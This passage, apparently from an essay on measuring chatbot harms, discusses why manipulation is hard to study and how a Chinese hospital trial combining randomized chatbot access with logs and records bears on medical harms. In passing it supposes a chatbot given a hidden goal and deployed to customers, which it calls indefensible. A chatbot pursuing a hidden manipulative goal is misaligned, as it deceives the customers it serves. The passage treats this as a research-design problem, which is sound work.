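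Manipulation is harder to study this way. A developer couldn't defensibly give its chatbot a hidden goal and deploy it to real customers. The developer could compare two safeguards that it would be willing to launch, but it would rarely know what people bought or how they voted afterward.

For medical harms, the Chinese hospital trial comes closest to what a developer would need, because it combined randomized access with chatbot logs and hospital records. The hospital records showed what doctors prescribed, but not which patients needed the medicine. A developer that repeated the trial would have to follow patients long enough to learn whether those who left without a prescription recovered as well as the others.
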